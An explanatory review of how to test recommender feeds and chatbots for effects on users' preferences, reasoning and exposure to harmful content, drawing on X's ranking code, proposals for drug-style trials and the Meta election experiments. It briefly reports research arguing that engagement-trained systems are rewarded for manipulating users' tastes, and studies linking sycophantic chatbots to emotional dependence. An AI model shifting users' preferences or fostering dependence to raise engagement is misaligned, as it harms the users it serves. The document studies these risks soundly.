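# Testing AI Systems for Effects on Preferences, Independent Reasoning and the Spread of Harmful Content

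## What is being tested, and what a test has to show

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the products on a shop's front page. A chatbot is a program that writes answers to what the user types, using a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Both respond to their users, who respond in turn. Critics have argued for years that this loop changes users in ways nobody chose. They fear that it alters what people want, weakens their ability to think without help, or shows harmful material to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Others reply that the software mostly gives people what they were already looking for. Tests could settle much of this dispute, but only certain kinds of test can do so because of how the systems work.

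### How a feed orders posts

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of academics and industry veterans, describes four stages of building a feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then uses quick, shallow calculations to pick candidates from a pool that can run to billions of items. Next, it scores each candidate for this user at this moment and sorts them by score. Last, it adjusts the order for side goals such as variety. X (formerly Twitter) published a much fuller version of its feed's code in August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk-through of that code, a few thousand posts enter, 50 survive the scoring and 35 reach the screen.

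The score is where most of the argument lies. A company may want users who are content and still around next year, but no single post comes with feedback on that. It does come with feedback on engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and viewing time, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason why nearly every large feed ranks by predicted engagement. A statistical model, trained on records of what people did with earlier posts, estimates how likely this user is to take each possible action. The system then adds the estimates up. Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, wrote the sum roughly like this:

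score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Weights are negative for unwelcome actions such as hiding a post. X's version has about sixty terms. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, partly because replies are rarer and would otherwise have little effect on the score. The weights multiply probabilities, so a post does not gain half a point for each like it has received.

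Suppose three posts compete for the top of one person's feed. The probabilities here are invented; the weights in the last column are X's.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with like 0.5, reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| A report on the local hospital | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| A politician's insult to the user's own party | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

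With equal weights, the photo comes first and the insult last. With the heavier weight on replies, the insult comes first, since its reply term alone is 5 × 0.08 = 0.40. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both columns. The predicted reply may well be furious. Moehring and colleagues class commenting as an ambiguous signal because people comment both on what they like and on what they can't stand.

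Something close to this seems to have happened on X. Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and compared the posts with the values those users said they held. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to have an outsized influence on what the feed showed next. People tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. The study was observational, so the effect of replies on later posts is inferred. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported that inference. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to win attention), and that the company had since raised its weight for friends' posts. The published code makes this change by adding 15 to the reply weight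 for original posts between accounts that follow each other. That would raise the holiday photo in the table to 0.55, back above the insult.

A chatbot composes each answer afresh instead of sorting a pool of candidates, so nobody can list in advance the items it might show, and two people who type the same question may get different text. Each answer also depends on what the person has already written, so a long conversation can lead to answers that no single test question would have produced. A chatbot also has no obvious plainer version to compare it with, whereas a feed can be compared with one that shows the newest posts first. Someone without the chatbot might use a search engine, ask a friend, or do the work themselves.

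### The three effects

Preference shift is a change in what a user wants, as distinct from the system learning what the user already wanted. A feed that shows ever more cycling videos to a lifelong cyclist has learned what she likes. If the same feed shows them to a man with no interest in bicycles, and after six months he cares about little else, his preferences have shifted. By the end, the two users' click records could look much the same. Eckles points to an experiment that Facebook ran before the 2012 US presidential election, in which over a million Americans got a feed with more hard news from established outlets. A preliminary analysis found that they knew more about politics, voted in greater numbers and had changed some of their policy preferences. A shift is not bad merely because a feed caused it, and few people would call all of these effects harmful.

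In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training a system to maximise engagement over a long period rewards it for moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more material exists that suits them. They demonstrated this with simulated users, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how far it happens to real ones.

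Cognitive autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make decisions by their own reasoning, free of manipulation or undue dependence. A student who has a chatbot solve her algebra homework all term might get excellent homework marks but do worse in the exam, without the chatbot, than if she had worked through the problems herself. A test can detect this loss only if it measures her performance after the chatbot's help has ended. Manipulation is harder to detect, because a person may be satisfied with a belief that someone else's software steered them into.

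Amplification is the extra exposure an algorithm gives to some material compared with a stated baseline feed. After mobs attacked mosques and refugee shelters in British towns in the summer of 2024, Amnesty International (2025) examined X's published algorithm and concluded that the platform's design had played a central role in spreading the false narratives behind the violence. Code can show that a ranking formula favours provocative posts, but it takes measurement to find out how many more people saw a given falsehood than would have seen it in another feed. Epstein's team had another feed for comparison, the one X builds from the accounts a user follows. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely than agreeable ones to get into the algorithmic feed, though such posts are not necessarily harmful.

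### Why ordinary software tests miss all of them

Programmers routinely run unit tests, which check that a piece of code returns the right output for a given input, and integration tests, which check that an update has not broken the rest of the software. Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), an opinion essay, likens this to checking a drug for contaminants but never testing its active ingredients. A unit test on the table above would confirm that the insult scores 0.41 and goes to the top, so the code would pass. No test of the code alone can detect what six months of such feeds do to the reader, because that happens outside the code.

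Companies do run tests on people, including A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare the results. What they learn depends on which outcomes they measure. Large platforms also look at survey answers, and Eckles says that they typically do not just maximise short-run engagement. But Carroll and colleagues point out that if companies measure success by engagement, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still do well, as long as the user kept clicking.

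Publishing the code does not close the gap either. When Twitter first released its ranking code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the trained models were missing, and that even with them, understanding the feedback loop between users and algorithm would take experiments. The 2026 release addresses part of the first problem. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's vice-president of product said that outsiders can now run some of the systems, including the ranker. Experiments are still needed to understand the feedback loop, because no code release includes the users.

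### Compared with what?

Each of the three effects is the difference between what happened when a person used the system and what that person would have wanted, worked out or seen without it. Nobody can observe both, because the same person cannot use a feed and not use it for the same six months. A test therefore has to compare users with other people who did not use the system, and the comparison is only as good as the match between the two groups.

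An easy way to test for an effect is to compare heavy users with light ones. Suppose heavy users of a feed average 60 on a 100-point scale of hostility towards the other political party, and light users average 50. The feed may have made the heavy users more hostile, but it may also be that hostile people enjoy a political feed more, or that retired people have both more time to scroll and stronger party loyalties. A researcher can adjust for traits such as age and party, but only those she thought of and managed to measure.

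Random assignment avoids this problem. A researcher tosses a coin for each volunteer, then gives the feed to those who get heads and the alternative to those who get tails. The toss has no connection with anyone's temper or age, so the two groups start out alike on average, including in traits that nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed is the cause. If the groups finish at 54 and 52, most of the ten-point gap between heavy and light users probably reflected differences between people who like to scroll and people who don't. A study that randomly assigns real users during their ordinary use of a product is called a field experiment.

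The baseline is the alternative that the second group gets, and "the effect of the feed" has no clear meaning without a stated baseline. Facebook's 2012 experiment compared extra hard news with the site's usual ranking, so it showed that ranking can matter but not whether the usual ranking was better or worse than showing the newest posts first. A newest-first feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because it rewards accounts that post all day. Carroll and colleagues use a feed of random items as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. For a chatbot, the baseline might be a search engine or no AI help, and that choice could determine whether the chatbot looks harmful.

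The length of a test can also change its result. Eckles gives the example of a relative who constantly posts about politics you dislike. A ranked feed hides most of those posts and shows you the family news and fishing posts instead. If you switch to newest-first for an afternoon, you see far more opposing opinion, so the ranked feed appears to have been shutting it out. If you stay on newest-first for longer, you may lose patience and unfollow the relative, and then you see less opposing opinion than the ranked feed would have shown you. A comparison of the two rankings at a single moment misses the unfollowing and so gets the direction of the effect wrong. An experiment that keeps people in their assigned groups for months has a chance of getting it right.

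### How big is an effect?

Studies in this field measure outcomes such as hostility, exam marks and beliefs on different scales. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (s.d.), the typical spread of scores across people. If hostility scores have an s.d. of 20 points, the gap between 54 and 52 is an effect of 0.1 s.d. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the baseline group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 s.d. would move them to about the 69th.

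Detecting small effects requires large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations by the conventional statistical standard, an experiment needs about 63 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes nearly 1,600 per group. A trial with 100 people per group that finds no effect is therefore very weak evidence against an effect of 0.1, which might still matter a good deal on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. An average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed. An average increase of two points in hostility could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in twenty moved by forty and the rest didn't move at all.

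People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do. Some want systems with a wide reach to go through staged trials before public release, as new drugs do; the Wired essay proposes this. Others expect such trials to find little, because they think algorithms mostly follow what users already want. A third group, including Moehring and colleagues, would test systems while they are in use, with experiments that last a year or more and independent auditors to check the results.

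## The case for trials before release

In August 2019, Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Berkeley research centre CHAI (the Center for Human-Compatible AI), and Olaf Groth called for drug-style trials in a Wired essay. They criticised news feeds that use reinforcement learning, a technique in which software tries things out and repeats whatever earns a reward, such as a click. In their comparison with drugs, the feeds' untested power to change users corresponds to the active ingredient. They argued that the feeds' designers had wrongly treated people's tastes as fixed. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) summarises their charge that these feeds, along with bots that amplify targeted messages, had increased political radicalism.

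Nitzberg and Groth wanted an expert agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The agency would set trigger points, the conditions under which a system must be reviewed. Testing would begin with a simulation of second- and third-order effects, then move to a small group of users, and only then to the whole market. For example, a new ranking formula for a video app might directly lead people to watch more videos about crime. A second-order effect might be that they become more afraid of their neighbours. A third-order effect might be that video makers notice crime videos do well and film more of them.

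The claim about radicalism is disputed, but the proposal does not depend on it. Not knowing whether a feed radicalises people is a reason to test it before billions of people use it.

### Two other proposals

Tutt (2017) had already proposed such an agency in *An FDA for Algorithms*. The paper argued that some algorithms are too complex for buyers to judge, that courts would struggle to trace their harms to a responsible person, and that a few could do grave damage, so lawsuits after the event would come too late. Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, sketched a scale that runs from programs that follow fixed instructions, through "black boxes" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, to systems that improve themselves. Only the most opaque, complex and dangerous kinds would need approval, which could carry limits. For example, a driving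 program might be approved for highways only, with legal penalties for using it elsewhere.

Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car was fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence. Even a car with no fatal accidents would have to drive about 265 million miles to meet it. Feeds have no comparable agreed measure, and Tutt did not propose one. He wrote that programs that predict which films people will want to watch "are not necessarily dangerous if they fail", but Nitzberg and Groth were worried about recommenders that work as intended.

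Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a trial in Harvard Business Review (2021) for programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. Such programs' predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a widely used program rates a woman as a poor worker, nobody hires her, and her lack of a career then seems to confirm the rating. In the trial, a hiring program would score all the applicants but decide the outcome only for a random half, while human recruiters would decide for the rest.

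Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program rates 300 people in the recruiters' half as bad prospects. The recruiters hire 100 of them anyway, and 80 do well. The program was wrong about those 80, and nobody would have learned this in the half where its rating was final. The trial doesn't show how the 200 whom the recruiters also rejected would have done. If recruiters share the program's biases, they will reject the same people and the trial will miss much of the error. A trial shows what happens when people use a program, not what the program relies on, so Véliz was asking too much in also hoping that trials would show whether a program's predictions rest on causes or on mere correlations.

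The same loop occurs in feeds, though her article is not about them. If the software predicts that a man will like cycling videos and shows him fifty a day, his clicks result partly from the prediction.

### The argument moves to chatbots

By 2025, writers on health were comparing chatbots to medical products. Ruani (2025), in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, complains that companies have rushed chatbots to the public since 2022 without the safety trials that medicines must undergo. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites suicides after long chatbot relationships and psychotic episodes among users, and calls current safety evaluation reactive. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes treating ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as high-risk products, like medical devices, and evaluating their effects on public health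 before release. It also calls for a public register where users, families and health professionals could report harm. *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, a February 2026 commentary in Psychiatric Times, demands stress tests for every new model and for those already on the market.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, extended the idea to AI products in general by calling for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He was concerned about the safety of increasingly capable AI and did not single out feeds. According to a Chinese report of the same podcast interview, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that convincing the FDA about a new drug costs around a billion dollars and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

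### The shared argument

These writers differ about which systems to test, but their reasoning has a common core:

1. Feeds and chatbots reach very many people, often before anyone has measured what they do to their users.
2. Some of their effects may be hard to reverse.
3. The companies gain from engagement, so they have little reason to look for harms that come with more of it.
4. Users cannot detect the effects themselves.
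5. A trial before release would detect enough of the harm to be worth its cost and delay.

If all five claims hold, a company should have to show trial results before it offers a system to everyone. The first four are mainly factual, while the last also involves a judgement about which trade-offs are worthwhile.

The number of people a chatbot reaches is the easiest part of the case to establish. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week. At that scale, a harm affecting one user in 10,000 would affect 70,000 people. But a harm that rare is hard to find before release. A trial would need about 30,000 chatbot users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and one case would prove little, because some people develop mental illness without using a chatbot.

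A company can often restore last month's ranking for every user within a day, which makes software easier to withdraw than a pill that a patient has already swallowed. The case for trials before release therefore depends on changes that persist in users after the system is withdrawn, or on influence over events that cannot be repeated, such as elections. To test for lasting changes, researchers can remove the system and measure people again weeks or months later.

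Companies that sell advertising in their feeds earn more when people use the feeds more. Showing that this leads them to neglect harm requires evidence, which company records could supply. The records might show how often a firm kept a change that raised engagement after its own surveys had found users worse off. Training a system for engagement may itself favour changing users, as Carroll and colleagues argued. The profit motive for engagement doesn't fit Véliz's examples well, because a hiring program earns nothing from engagement. The problem in that case is that the employer pays for the program while the applicant suffers from its mistakes.

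*We Need an FDA for Algorithms*, an interview in Nautilus, compares the effects of algorithms to those of medicines. Someone who drinks a bottle of coloured liquid and collapses the next day knows it was poison, but weighing up a medicine's subtler effects takes expert analysis. An experiment could test whether users can detect a feed's effects on them. Researchers would ask people how the feed had changed them, then compare their answers with the measured difference between randomly assigned groups. If the two matched, users could judge for themselves and the case for an agency would be weaker.

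Whether the cost of a trial is reasonable depends heavily on the product. A billion-dollar trial might be reasonable for a chatbot with 700 million users, but it would bankrupt almost any start-up. A trial can also delay something useful, and statistics cannot determine how many months of access to a better tutor are worth a small risk to people's reasoning. Advocates of approval would place the burden of proof on the company, so a product would be held back while the evidence is unclear.

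### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Tutt replied to sceptics mainly with historical examples. In 1937 an American manufacturer mixed a foul-tasting antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet but poisonous liquid normally used in antifreeze, and sold it without checking whether it was toxic. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale. In 1960 another company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market abroad. The FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even the most cursory animal trials. During that year, evidence emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. It disabled thousands of children worldwide, but only a handful in the United States. Congress then required strictly controlled clinical trials.

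The two disasters support different policies. A basic toxicity test would have caught the 1937 poison. The delay protected most American families from thalidomide while patients elsewhere were already taking it. A feed whose harms take years to appear is more like thalidomide, and it might pass a short trial.

The comparison with drug regulation is strongest in showing that required testing produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute (2024) points out that much of the drug industry was opaque before the FDA existed, and the agency's demands made firms invest in research and documentation. Similarly, a company that must prove something about its feed's effects has to measure them first.

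The sequence of drug testing can also be applied fairly well to AI systems. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, matched its phases to stages of testing medical software. Developers first check the program's accuracy on stored data, then watch how doctors use it in realistic settings. A clinical trial then compares doctors who have the program with doctors who do not, and monitoring continues after release. Nitzberg and Groth's scheme follows much the same order, from simulation to a few users to the whole market.

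### Where it strains

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people, in which those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but they did not fix how long each person used it, the way a drug trial can fix a dose. The association may therefore arise simply because lonely people talk to the chatbot more.

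Some participants in a chatbot trial may not use the chatbot as assigned, but defenders of trials can answer that patients in drug trials skip pills too. Drug researchers deal with this by comparing everyone assigned the drug with everyone not assigned it, regardless of how much each person took. The same comparison works for a chatbot. It measures the effect of offering the product, which is close to what people need to know when deciding whether to release it, though the average may hide serious harm to a few heavy users.

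A harder problem is that AI products keep changing. A pill's molecule stays the same, but companies frequently retrain their feeds and update their chatbots. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that the FDA has struggled to fit its requirements to rapidly changing software. Park and colleagues accept that a system that keeps learning may need to repeat several phases of testing at the same time.

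Nitzberg and Groth address this with trigger points, so that only some changes would send a system back for review. Someone still has to decide which changes those are. X's extra reply weight for friends' posts changed one term in a formula, yet it could reorder a whole feed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme for AI could adapt faster than older regimes by leaving detailed rules to agencies, but an agency free to rewrite the rules would still have to work out which updates matter. Another approach is to examine the system as one would a professional. According to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether some medical devices that use generative AI should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks. Such an exam is quick to repeat after an update, but it tests the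 quality of the answers and not how a year of them affects the patient.

The comparison with drug trials is most awkward for effects on people outside the trial. Drugs can have such effects too, as thalidomide's harm to unborn children showed, but a feed also changes what other people write. In *Randomized Experiments Can't Always Detect Equilibrium Effects*, the blogger squidgetx (2023) gives the example of switching off ranking for a few users for a couple of weeks. Those users would see a flood of mediocre posts and hate it. But people publish so many mediocre posts partly because ranking hides the bad ones. If feeds had never been ranked, much of that material might not exist, so the trial would make ranking look better than it is.

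Medical researchers partly solve this problem with cluster trials, which randomly assign whole hospitals instead of individual patients. A regulator could do the same with towns or schools, so that most of a person's friends were on the same version of the feed. But twenty towns give far fewer independent comparisons than 20,000 separate people, and a national newspaper will not change its headlines to suit a feed used in only ten towns. Nitzberg and Groth's scheme would have to detect effects like this change in headlines in its simulation stage, before any real user had seen the feed.

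## The case that algorithms mostly follow what users want

A trial before release is worth running only if there is harm to find, and many social scientists who study feeds expect it to find little. They think that people who see extreme or false material online have mostly gone looking for it. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

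Suppose a man who already resents immigrants finds a link to a far-right YouTube channel on a web forum and subscribes. YouTube then puts the channel's new videos on his front page. This saves him a search, but he would have watched the videos anyway, and if YouTube removed the channel, he could find its videos elsewhere. If most viewers of such videos are like him, a different algorithm would do little to change viewers' beliefs.

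### Who sees extreme material

Rothschild and four colleagues set out the evidence for this view in a review of the research. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argued that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme material the average person sees, and how far algorithms are to blame for it. Fewer than 10% of YouTube viewers saw any video from an extremist channel in autumn 2020. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. A few people also account for most of the exposure:

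| Material | Heaviest viewers | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist YouTube channels, July to December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 US election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts, around the 2016 US election | 1% of users | 70% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016 to 2019 | Less than 1% of Americans | 85% |

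According to the YouTube figures, a typical member of the heavy group saw nearly 60 times as much extremist material as a typical user outside it.

The heavy viewers may not have wanted the material to begin with, because a feed that drew a few per cent of its users into extremism would produce much the same concentration of viewing. Budak and colleagues therefore also looked at who these viewers were and how they reached the videos. People who watched extremist channels were more likely than others to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived from fringe sites such as 4chan. In one study, 41% of views of far-right videos followed a link from outside YouTube, while 36% came directly after another video on the site. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. Bots that followed the recommendations watched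 less partisan material than the people whose viewing histories they had copied. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its audience moved to similar sites, and overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall.

This is good evidence that recommendations were not the main route to extremist videos in those years, but weaker evidence about where the demand came from. If a man subscribed to a channel in 2018 because YouTube had recommended it in 2017, his later visits would look like his own choice. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback loops make it hard to separate demand from the algorithm's influence.

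They still want companies held to account for the small groups that see the most false and extreme content, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest. They also expect more of this content outside the United States and Western Europe. Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding and dealing with false or misleading content in 2020, but only 13% of that time went on material from outside the United States. Other researchers dispute the reassuring picture even for Western countries. A rival commentary in Nature, described in Scientific American, argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

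### The experiments with Meta

The best-known evidence on attitudes comes from studies of the 2020 US presidential election by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and a team of academics led by Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, and Talia Stroud, a communication researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. According to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the writing. But Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes the project's appointed observer, Michael Wagner, who praised the studies as rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers."

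Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers a newest-first feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left the others on the usual ranked feed. Around 40,000 people took part across Facebook and Instagram, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). Those on the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms.

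Switching to a chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Iyer reports that uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Facebook's ranking had therefore been showing people more uncivil content, but less content from untrustworthy sources, than a chronological feed would have.

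Three months of this produced no significant change in political attitudes. The main measure was affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect an average effect of about 0.03 standard deviations on this measure. They also found no significant difference in how far people disagreed on issues, what they knew about the news, or whether they said they had voted.

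A second experiment tested the fear of "echo chambers", in which people hear mostly from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Friends, pages and groups counted as like-minded if they scored 0.4 or below for a liberal user, or 0.6 or above for a conservative user. The team then had Facebook rank all posts from like-minded sources lower for a randomly chosen half of the participants, including non-political posts such as holiday photos.

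On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 267 posts, of which 143 came from like-minded sources. People in the other group saw 255, of which 92 were like-minded. The like-minded share fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share of posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources that leaned neither way accounted for most of the difference.

Nyhan and colleagues listed eight attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about election fraud. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.) of zero. The eighth estimate was a 0.056 s.d. increase in how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all eight measures. It also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less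 political knowledge, and none was statistically significant.

When people in the group shown fewer like-minded posts did see one, they were more likely to react to it or comment on it than people with the usual feed. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm can't fully counteract people's preference for like-minded content. Another possible explanation is that the like-minded posts that got through were the most engaging ones, since a demoted post appears only if the system scores it highly enough to overcome the demotion.

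The reduction in like-minded political content may also have been smaller than it sounds. The treated group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only 6.9% of the posts the median Facebook user saw were about politics. If the same share applied here, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day from people who also had other sources of political information, such as television and family. Nyhan and colleagues offer this as one reason for the null results, along with how hard it is to change people's minds during a presidential campaign.

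A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds and likewise found no significant effect on polarization. UT Austin News quotes Stroud and Tucker as saying they did not know why attitudes had held steady. Perhaps three months was too short, the platforms had already been around too long, or people got their information from too many other places.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

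Critics of YouTube feared that each recommended video would pull viewers further in one direction. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with a total of 8,883 people, using a website that looked like YouTube and contained real YouTube videos and recommendations.

In the first three, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then picked the next from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos. Some participants, chosen at random, got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. The others got balanced lists, with two videos on each side. Everyone answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

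The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Opinions moved much less. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Almost all the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. That experiment had the largest sample, so the shifts are hard to dismiss, but the second experiment covered the same issue and found neither shift.

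The first video had a clearer effect. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the first video made no discernible difference. Liu and colleagues cite the effect in the slanted group as evidence that their method could detect persuasion. Slanted recommendations may also prolong the influence of the first video a person watches.

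The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube serves ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series about the minimum wage that either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalating series had no additional effect on their opinions.

An obvious objection to Liu and colleagues' experiments is that 23 minutes is too short to turn anyone into an extremist. They reply that persuasion experiments are usually far shorter. In their review of a decade of such studies in one journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of the studies still found strong effects. This is a good answer for immediate effects but not for the effects of two years of nightly viewing. They acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out effects of long exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group. The second limitation is serious because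 Budak and colleagues found that exposure to extreme material is concentrated in a small minority of people.

### Meta's emergency measures

The Meta experiments also have a problem, which is that Facebook's ranked feed changed while Guess and colleagues were comparing it with the newest-first feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, which Guess and colleagues did not report. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, these changes were meant to slow the spread of viral content and increase the moderation of inflammatory posts.

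Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used separate Facebook data to estimate how much this mattered. After election day, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24%. The drop lasted until early March 2021, covering more than half of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues warned that readers of the original study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protected people from misinformation.

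Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one, or about 59 posts for every 100. If the emergency measures lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them. That would still be less than in the newest-first feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

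Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that Guess and colleagues had written in the original paper that their results might have been different with another ranking system as the comparison. But readers could not have learned from this caveat that the comparison feed had changed partway through the study. The change also matters for the attitude results, because if Facebook's ordinary feed was more inflammatory than the one the control group saw, the study may have understated the usual effect of ranking on attitudes. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta has nonetheless cited the research as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

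### Years of earlier use

Many participants had used Facebook for years before the experiments began. If the feed had already shaped their opinions, three months of a different feed might not undo that influence. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their experiment could not measure such cumulative effects. They found no evidence that the results differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook, but this is only partly reassuring, since even someone who joined in 2018 had used the feed for two years. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and they note that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

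However, a later study of X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found that switching the algorithm on shifted some political opinions, while switching it off had no comparable effect.

### "No detectable effect" and "no effect"

The Meta studies showed that certain changes to feeds, lasting a few months, had average political effects too small to detect. This is a narrower finding than the common summary that feeds do not affect politics. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, which hardly matters if it happens once.

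Whether a small effect matters over a decade depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose a feed raises hostility by 0.01 s.d. every three months, which is too little for either experiment to detect reliably. If none of it fades, the total after ten years is 0.4 s.d., a large change. If half of the total fades every three months, it never exceeds 0.02 s.d. A three-month experiment can't distinguish between these cases. Budak and colleagues cite research showing that effects on attitudes tend to decay quickly, which favours the smaller number for typical users, though they think harm is more likely to build up in people with frequent, intense exposure.

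The experiments also had the limitation that squidgetx described, in that they changed individuals' feeds but left the rest of the platform as it was. Iyer notes that people on the newest-first feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that the study by Guess and colleagues did not cover how ranking changes what people choose to post. The political scientist Kevin Munger went further in his newsletter, Never Met a Science. He argued that researchers should not expect to find the significant effects by studying individual users at all, because content producers respond so strongly to feedback from platforms. A politician who has learned that insults bring replies will post insults to all his followers, whichever feed they use. If they all come to dislike the other party more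 as a result, an experiment comparing the two feeds will find no difference.

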